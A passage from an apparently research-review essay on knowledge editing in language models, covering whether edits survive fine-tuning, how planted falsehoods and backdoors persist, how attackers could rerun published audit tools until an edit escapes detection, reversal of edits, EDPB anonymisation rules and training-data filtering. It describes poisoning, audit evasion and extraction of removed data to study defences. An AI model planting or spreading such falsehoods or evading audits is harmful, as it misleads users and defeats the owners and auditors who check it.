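Two related methods train models to reason step by step from edited facts and ignore irrelevant ones. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that most other methods got much worse as the number of edits grew. It also found 1,852 cases in a common benchmark where the final answer to a multi-step question was identical to the new answer in one of the edits, so a model could score well by copying it. Adding distractors to such cases sharply lowered most methods' scores. A successor, *Reason-KE++* (2025), adds reinforcement learning and gains about 5% on average. Both methods protect an edit from irrelevant information, which is a different problem from protecting it against a user who disputes it.

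### Edits after further training

People often train a model further after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited four models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning tasks. They trained either all the weights or, with LoRA, only small added matrices. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 zsRE edits that succeeded before and after fine-tuning.

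| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99 | 85 | 99 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78 | 44 | 81 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93 | 55 | 25 |
| Llama2-7B | MEMIT | 51 | 47 | 10 |
| Llama2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93 | 50 | 24 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA, with an average relative loss of 38% against 29%. But full fine-tuning reduced editing success by 74% in Llama2-7B and by under 5% in GPT-J. Auditors therefore can't rely on it to remove planted falsehoods from a suspect model, and developers can't assume their corrections will survive it.

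They also report that training only the edited layers removes more edits than training every layer, which would be useful for cleaning a model, but the evidence is doubtful. In their comparison on Llama2-7B with AlphaEdit, 98% of 100 edits and 90.55% of 1,000 edits survived training of every layer, but those are exactly the figures that their main results give for GPT2-XL. For Llama2-7B, the main results give 61% and 57% with the same training method, compared with 66% and 58% when they trained only the edited layers. On those figures, training only the edited layers removed no more edits than training every layer. More than half of the edits survived either way, on CounterFact's looser test of success.

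The study was motivated by both harmful and beneficial edits, but it used the same two benchmarks throughout and had no separate set of malicious edits. Edits from zsRE generally degraded more than those from CounterFact. This doesn't show that true statements are more fragile than false ones, because zsRE also has the stricter test. The best evidence on hostile edits concerns backdoors. Youssef and colleagues cite a method that plants them by editing with as few as 15 examples, and its designers say the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

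These results favour the attacker in two ways. In the individual cases Cheng and colleagues read, the edits that lasted tended to have common words as their new answers, such as "English" or "piano", while rarer ones such as "Lecanorales" tended to disappear. The pattern is loose, since "Poland" and "Philadelphia" disappeared too. But someone planting a falsehood can choose a common word, whereas a developer has to use the correct one. The attacker can also edit last. If a supplier fine-tunes a model on news articles before planting a falsehood, the falsehood only has to survive the buyer's training, while a developer's corrections have to survive every customer's training.

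Planted falsehoods that last may be easier to detect. Edits that survived had changed the model's internal activity more than edits that didn't, and larger changes are easier to detect. AlphaEdit's edits fit this pattern, since EditScope could hardly read them from the weights and fine-tuning generally weakened them more than MEMIT's. Two editors are too few to establish a rule, but a falsehood that is both hidden and durable may be harder to plant than one that is only hidden or only durable.

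### Does it help an edit to be true?

A correction may agree with the rest of what the model knows, whereas a planted falsehood usually contradicts it. This is the strongest reason to expect hardening to help true edits more, but it doesn't apply when a fact has changed since the model was trained. If a company appoints a new chief executive, nearly everything the model has learned about who runs it identifies the previous one, so a true update contradicts that knowledge just as a falsehood would.

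The tests by Ma and colleagues allow a rough comparison of true and false edits. With ROME, true updates to GPT-J survived a related passage in 84% of cases and the doubt prompts in 46%, compared with 56% and 17% for false statements in Llama-2-7B-chat. The true updates did about as well on paraphrases (74% against 75%) and much worse on fill-in-the-blank questions (37% against 67%). The models and the facts differed, so the gaps may not be due to whether the edits were true.

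In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) planted false CounterFact answers, then ran the same editor again with the two answers swapped. This allows a closer comparison, between a false edit and a true one for the same fact in the same model. With ROME, true edits took hold no better than false ones. On GPT-2 XL, the false answer won on 97.7% of paraphrases after the first edit, and the true answer won on 96.1% after the second. On GPT-J the figures were 99.8% and 97.9%. The score for neighbouring subjects rose after the true edit, from 75.6% to 78.4% on GPT-2 XL and from 79.0% to 83.9% on GPT-J, as expected, since those subjects share the true answer.

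The scores were already close to 100% and nobody challenged the answers, so the experiment can't show whether true edits hold up better when challenged. The true edits also started from a model that had just been edited. No published experiment appears to have compared true and false edits using the same model, equally plausible answers and the same challenges. Slocum and colleagues come closest to explaining what would matter, since the falsehoods they planted took hold best when the model already treated them as likely. That would make plausibility the important factor, and a careful attacker can choose a plausible falsehood.

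### Measures that favour the owner

If hardening protects planted edits as well as corrective ones, protection has to depend on something the legitimate owner has and an attacker lacks. The simplest option is a copy of the weights from before each edit, which the owner can use to see exactly what changed and undo it. A buyer who receives a tampered model has no such copy unless the supplier truthfully names the original model and its maker still offers it. After a removal edit, the copy is also a risk, because it still contains the private address or dangerous procedure that the edit removed.

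Owners can also try to reverse an edit without a copy. Caddeo and colleagues found that, after ROME's second edit, the original answer was again more probable than the false one in 99.9% of cases. The formula for ROME explains why this works so well. Write the first edit as W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk)bᵀ, where k is the subject's key, v₁ is the value that produces the falsehood, and bᵀk = 1. The edited matrix then gives W′k = v₁. A second edit with the same key and a new value v₂ gives

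W″ = W′ + (v₂ − v₁)bᵀ = W + (v₂ − Wk)bᵀ

The false value v₁ has cancelled out. This cancellation requires editing the same layer with the same key. An owner who guesses the wrong layer leaves the planted edit in place and adds another on top, and questioning might then bring back the falsehood. Reversal also carries a small risk of collapsing the model. This happened in about 0.4% of the ROME runs on GPT-2 XL, both after the first edit and after the second, but in none of the MEMIT runs.

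*SAKE* is much more pessimistic about reversal, citing work in which inverse edits failed to restore the model and badly hurt its performance. The disagreement may come from the effects of many overlapping edits, since Caddeo and colleagues tested one edit and one reversal at a time. Anyone who has the weights can use reversal, including someone who downloads a corrected model and wants to restore the error.

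Storing edits outside the weights makes them easier to inspect and remove. SAKE keeps a separate map for each fact. SoLA, one of several modular methods that Caddeo and colleagues review, gives each edit its own small add-on and switches it on for relevant questions. The model's owner can list these modules and delete a bad one without disturbing the rest. Anyone else who obtains the full package can delete them too, so modules suit corrections in a hosted service but can't secure removals in a published model. They also don't stop an attacker from editing the underlying weights.

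A signed update record would list every edit and carry a digital signature, which shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show that the edits are true or the list complete. Youssef and colleagues want platforms to check that a published model is the result of the training its page describes. For a few ROME edits, a checker could apply the listed changes to the original model and compare the matrices. Further training is harder to repeat exactly, so someone could hide a small edit in the differences between the published model and the checker's copy. A record of removals has the added drawback of telling readers what to look for.

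Youssef and colleagues also propose training models to accept edits only from someone with a "private key". An edit made without the key would damage the model's general abilities, making tampering obvious. They acknowledge that this may be hard to build and offer no working version. The key would not protect against the person who holds it, including a dishonest supplier or employee, or against false text in the prompt. The larger difficulty is fine-tuning. Customers want to train open models on their own documents, but training on documents is also an effective way to plant a falsehood, so a scheme that allows customers to fine-tune would have to detect training that plants falsehoods.

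The other proposal is an "Edit Declaration Badge", which hosting platforms would give to publishers who disclose which facts they changed and how. These publishers would also get a prominent place in curated collections. The scheme is voluntary because compulsory checks would be difficult to run. But an attacker could declare ten honest corrections, leave out the planted falsehood and still receive the badge. Without checks, the badge might make a tampered model look more trustworthy than an undeclared one.

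### Audit tools in an attacker's hands

Researchers publish their audit tools, so an attacker can run them before releasing a model. Suppose a tool catches 90% of planted edits and each attempt is independent. An attacker then needs ten attempts on average to get an edit past it, and each attempt takes only minutes. An auditor who later runs the same tool with the same settings will find nothing, although the tool's published detection rate is still 90%.

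The attacker can also change methods. They can use AlphaEdit for an edit that EditScope would read from the weights, or train the model on thousands of documents to plant a falsehood that would otherwise fail under questioning. They can test an edit with a standard set of doubt prompts and strengthen it until it holds, as an honest developer would do with a correction.

Auditors would do better to publish their methods but withhold the particular questions, control facts and example edits they use, so that an attacker can prepare for the type of test but not the exact one. Keeping the tools secret would work poorly, since buyers need them and a determined attacker could build similar ones. Using several unrelated tools also raises the number of attempts an attacker needs. If getting past one tool takes ten attempts on average, adding a second that catches 90% of what escapes the first raises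 the average to a hundred.

An attacker can't change the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but an auditor can examine one years later with tools that didn't exist when the attacker tested it. Auditors lose this advantage with a hosted chatbot, because the company can replace the model at any time and the customer has no earlier version to examine.

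## How robust should each kind of edit be?

The hardening that keeps a correction in place can also keep a falsehood in place, so "as robust as possible" is a poor target for edits in general. How much an edit should withstand depends on its purpose. It also depends on what "robust" means, because the word covers four demands:

- The edit should hold against bare insistence. A user who only repeats that the answer is wrong has given the model no reason to change it.
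- It should yield to good evidence, such as a dated announcement that a company has changed its chief executive again.
- It should resist deliberate extraction. Someone who tries to recover the original answer with many questions, optimised prompts or the weights should fail.
- Its owner should be able to reverse it, which means finding the edit later and undoing it without disturbing the rest of the model.

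These demands can conflict. Insistence and evidence both arrive as text in a user's message, so a method that makes a model ignore one may make it ignore the other. To measure the difference, let h be the share of edits that survive bare insistence and y the share that give way to good evidence. Then

D = h + y − 1

is 1 for a model that always tells the two apart. It is 0 for a stubborn model that never changes its answer (h = 1, y = 0) and also 0 for one that always gives in (h = 0, y = 1). With ROME on Llama-2-7B-chat, about 17% of edits survived Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts, which offered no evidence. D therefore can't be higher than about 0.17, however well the model responds to evidence. Question extraction raised survival to 76%, but it probably leaves D near 0, because it throws away a pasted court ruling along with the objection.

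Good evidence is hard to recognise in a chat, because a user can paste a forged article and a model without a search tool can't check it. The model can sensibly reply that if the article is genuine, the chief executive is now the person it names. If the model wrongly accepts the claim, the harm is limited, because its weights don't change and the next user starts from the edited answer again.

Resisting extraction also conflicts with staying reversible, because a thief can use whatever the owner keeps for restoring the original answer.

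### Five kinds of edit

The table shows how the four demands apply to five kinds of edit. The last row reflects the interests of the people a planted falsehood would mislead.

| Edit | Hold against insistence | Yield to evidence | Resist extraction | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated fact | Yes | Yes, the fact may change again | Not needed | Yes |
| Disputed fact | Only on the point that sources disagree | Yes, this matters most | Not needed | Yes |
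| Private data | Yes | No | Yes, this matters most | Preferably not |
| Hazardous knowledge or safety behaviour | Yes | Rarely | Yes, this matters most | Refusals yes, removed knowledge no |
| Planted falsehood | No | Yes | No | Yes, by anyone who holds the model |

Under Ma and colleagues' doubt prompts, 40.7% of ROME edits in Llama-2-7B-chat reverted. The same figure would mean something different in each row.

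For an updated fact, such as a new chief executive, a 40.7% reversion rate means that about four in ten users who object hear the old name again. At least another 42% hear neither name, since only 17% of replies kept the edited answer. These users leave with their original mistake or a new one, which matters little for a chief executive but a great deal for a drug dose that regulators have withdrawn. The 40.7% comes from edits that planted false statements. ROME's true updates to GPT-J are closer to this case, and they reverted only a little less often, in 32% of cases. Extraction is not a concern, because the old answer is on public record. Erasing it would do harm, since the model should still know who ran the company in 2020.

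A disputed fact, such as the death toll of a battle, fits the usual form of an edit badly because the triple (s, r, o → o′) has room for only one answer. Inserting one estimate makes the model sound certain about something nobody knows. A better edited answer would give the range of estimates and say who holds which view. A reversion rate of 40.7% is hard to judge here, because the model may have moved from one respectable estimate to another. The move is a fault if the user's tone caused it, since the model is then giving each user the figure they insist on. D measures this problem, which the reversion rate alone does not.

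For private data, the 40.7% figure should be split by prompt, because one of the two doubt prompts names the original answer. A user who types in someone's address already has it, although the model's agreement could still help a stalker who is choosing between two addresses. The other prompt only objects, and by a rough estimate at least 22% of edits revert in response to it. Applied to 1,000 home addresses, that rate would expose about 220 people after one simple message each. This is only an illustration, because the test used public facts and a model may have learned an address less firmly. The model should not release the address in response to any argument in a chat either. If a hospital needs to confirm a patient's details, the software around the model should check who is asking. The owner rarely needs to reverse such an edit, because anyone entitled to the address can get it from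 the original records.

Hazardous knowledge usually consists of several steps. Suppose a dangerous procedure has five, a developer has edited each one separately, and each question has a 40.7% chance of reverting the edit it targets. Someone who asks one question about each step recovers the whole procedure 1.1% of the time (0.407⁵). Asking five questions about each step raises that to 68%, if the tries are independent and the questioner can tell right answers from wrong ones. Both assumptions favour the questioner. Still, a reversion rate that looks safe against one question per step is not safe against someone who asks repeatedly.

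Dong and colleagues note that factual editors like ROME are not well suited to safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, so the 40.7% doesn't carry over directly. A refusal that four in ten protesting users could overturn would be close to useless. Editors designed for safety give uneven results. When Dong and colleagues edited and tested models in the same language, only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently. In the other models the effect was much weaker, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and in some cases the edit made the model less safe. Refusals also have to survive other people's edits. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which a ROME edit that inserted an unethical response weakened a model's safety training on other topics too. Owners still need to be able to reverse refusals, because a refusal that is too broad blocks harmless questions.

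For a planted falsehood, a 40.7% reversion rate is good news, but less useful than it seems. To use it as a detection rate, an auditor also needs the false-positive rate. Most readers never object, so they get the falsehood even if the model would have dropped it when questioned. Sometimes no person is present to object. Youssef and colleagues also review an experiment in which groups of language models talk to each other. The attackers trained some models to be more persuasive, then edited falsehoods into them. The falsehoods spread more successfully to the unedited models as the conversation went on, and lasted longer when those models could look up earlier chats.

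### A legal standard for removing personal data

In Europe, a developer who removes personal data can measure the result against an outside standard. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to ensure that national regulators apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) consistently. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) responds to the Irish regulator's question about when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

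The board set two conditions. The likelihood that someone can extract personal data directly from the model has to be insignificant, and so does the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", meaning every person whose data went into training, so a low average likelihood across people is not enough.

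The test applies to a whole model, so a single edit can't satisfy it if the model still reveals other people's data. The GDPR continues to apply to a model that fails, but failing doesn't make the model unlawful.

The EDPB recognises in its opinion that some measures lower the chance of obtaining data through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model. An edit that only suppresses an address is such a measure, so it could meet the condition on queries and fail the one on direct extraction. The board also accepts that a model open to the public may need different testing from one that only a company's employees can use. It warns that a successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks that the developer tried. For example, a developer who tested a removal in 2025 would probably not have tried the unusual cuts of a question that Baser, Nawal and colleagues described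 in September 2026.

Newer guidance exists in draft. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted on 7 July 2026, update a 2014 opinion on which the AI opinion relied. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a post on a privacy-law blog, the public consultation runs until 30 October 2026, so the text may still change. The draft covers anonymisation in general. Four of its points would matter to someone who removes data from a model:

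- The likelihood of identifying a person need not be zero. It has to be insignificant in practice, for example because identification would take disproportionate time, money and labour.
- Attackers count. Depending on the circumstances, developers have to consider rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try.
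- Information can be anonymous for one party and personal for another, depending on what each can do with it.
- The likelihood of identification tends to grow as techniques improve, so it is good practice to reassess it from time to time.

The board gives no figure for "insignificant". On a plain reading, though, asking a short series of paraphrased questions is not a disproportionate effort. Patil and colleagues' chat attack recovered 29% of removed facts from 20 candidate answers, and that rate would be hard to call insignificant if the facts were home addresses.

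The draft also offers a way to tell leaks from lucky guesses. A conclusion about a person depends on that person's data if someone can draw it from the full dataset but not from a version without that person's records. Researchers on unlearning already make this comparison, but a developer seldom has the resources to train a second model for every person who asks for deletion. When the comparison is impossible, the EDPB allows the developer to show instead that general knowledge would have led to the same conclusion.

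### Harden corrections as far as possible

People who object to an update are often those who still believe the old answer. For example, a nurse who learned a withdrawn dose years ago may tell the model that the new dose is wrong. If her objection makes the model return to the old dose, the edit fails the readers who needed it. Ordinary use also challenges edits more than the standard tests do, since a related passage with no objection in it brought back the original answer for 26% of ROME edits. On this view, a correction has to hold up to count as one, so developers should use every method that works to make it robust.

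One reply is that hardening may make a model resist good objections as well as bad ones. Slocum and colleagues' document-trained models mostly kept their false facts even when the arguments against them were sound. A developer who used the same method for a correction could expect the same firmness, even if the correction turned out to be wrong. Supporters of hardening can answer that the developer would then retrain the model, but someone would first have to notice the error, which is harder when the model argues for it convincingly.

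Hardening an edit also has side effects. In Dong and colleagues' tests, stronger edits made most models repeat themselves. When the edit corrects a fact, the damage is likely to appear in related facts. A hospital might accept some damage elsewhere to keep a corrected dose in place, but accepting it to keep a chief executive's name correct would make little sense.

The remaining objection, that the same techniques help people who plant falsehoods, applies mainly to hardening that changes the weights.

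### Prefer edits that the owner can trace and undo

Developers make mistakes, and a faulty database can put a thousand wrong corrections into a model in one night. If each edit is recorded and can be switched off, the owner can remove the bad batch within hours, without first having to search the weights for unrecorded changes. Defenders of reversible edits would accept a correction that the model sometimes abandons when a user insists, because the owner can limit how long any mistake does harm. Users who argue with a wrong correction also sometimes get the right answer back, and the developer can use their complaints to find the error.

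People other than the owner can usually undo a reversible edit too, which makes such edits a poor choice for protecting secrets in a published model. Scale is another difficulty. Jiang and colleagues take their results as evidence that a moderate number of edits remain separable. A developer with ten thousand corrections would do better to keep a copy of the earlier weights, or to store the edits in modules outside the model, than to count on separating them later.

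It is also unclear how often anyone would use the switch. A company gains little from logging its corrections and being able to undo them unless somebody checks them against the facts. The case for reversibility is still strong for updated and disputed facts, because nothing about them needs to stay secret and the answers will probably change again.

### Keep secrets out of the model

Questioning cannot extract a fact from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds by removing text on dual-use biology (research with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the training data.

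Their filter first checked each training document for key terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed, and a small classifier judged the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more key terms, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

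They measured the result with WMDP's biology questions and found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four options. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that harder version and showed no visible loss on general benchmarks.

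Next they attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Earlier safeguards, added after training, have usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training. The comparison included circuit breaking, a strong safeguard of the earlier kind that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

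This comparison is discouraging for removal edits, because editing leaves material in the model for an attacker to recover, whereas an attacker has to supply that material to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 can run more. They expect the obstacle to be getting good data. Making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and actually dangerous material would be harder to collect.

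Filtering is an imperfect replacement for edits because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when someone both trained the model further and supplied the text. They add that where a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model may add little.

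Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can catch precise facts because they come from a small part of the training text, while rudeness or a willingness to comply needs no precise knowledge and emerges anyway. This is a hypothesis, but it gives a reason to handle refusals with training and outside controls even if filtering works for hazardous facts.

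Filtering is of limited use for personal data, mainly because deletion requests usually arrive after training, when filtering can't help the existing model. The filter also has to recognise what to remove, and a home address in a forum post is less conspicuous than a virology paper. Filtering still reduces how much a developer has to remove later. The EDPB lists it among the steps that regulators should examine, along with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model.

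The experiments also don't show what happens in stronger models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had no instruction training and were weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing biology from the chemistry and medicine that the filter left in.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching false biology. They had a commercial model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that documents rewritten one at a time don't add up to a coherent false belief. That explanation fits the success Slocum and colleagues had with a single consistent story told in tens of thousands of documents. Covering a whole subject with planted falsehoods would be a much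 larger job than planting one.

The other half of this view is control of access and outputs. A hosted service can check who is asking, limit the number of tries and block replies that contain an address. O'Brien and colleagues describe a way to combine filtering with access control that partly answers the objection about supplied text. A company could filter dual-use biology out of its model and keep the information in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. Such controls don't stop every attack, and they stop working once the weights are public or stolen. But they are the only option for a model that already contains the secret and is too expensive to train again.

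### Disagreements about facts and about costs

Part of the dispute between these views is empirical, so people on different sides could come to agree on it. Nobody has measured D for a hardened correction, so it is unclear whether an edit that withstands insistence must also withstand good evidence. It is also unclear how many real users object with evidence and how many only insist, how well filtering works in larger models, and whether a secret in a hosted model is more likely to leak through questions or through stolen weights.

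They could then still disagree about what to do, because errors don't cost everyone the same. Suppose an edit is right with probability q. Hardening saves b when the edit is right and an insistent user would otherwise have overturned it. It costs c when the edit is wrong and a user's objection would otherwise have exposed it. Hardening is worthwhile, if the two situations arise equally often, when

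q · b > (1 − q) · c, that is, when q > c ÷ (b + c).

If holding firmly to a mistake is as harmful as dropping a correction, a developer should harden any edit that is more likely right than wrong. If it is 99 times as harmful, the developer needs to be more than 99% sure that the edit is right. Two people can agree that a company's corrections are right 95% of the time and still disagree about whether to harden them, because one is thinking of corrections about chief executives and the other of corrections about drug doses.

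With secrets, too, tests can measure whether one address in a thousand still leaks, but whether that is tolerable depends on how much weight the person at that address gets against the people who use the model. The EDPB's phrase "any data subject" strongly favors that person. Developers face a similar choice about publishing weights. O'Brien and colleagues value open models for transparency, for research and because they spread power more widely. A developer who keeps the weights private to protect a removal gives up those benefits, and better tests can show how much protection this adds but not whether it is worth the loss.
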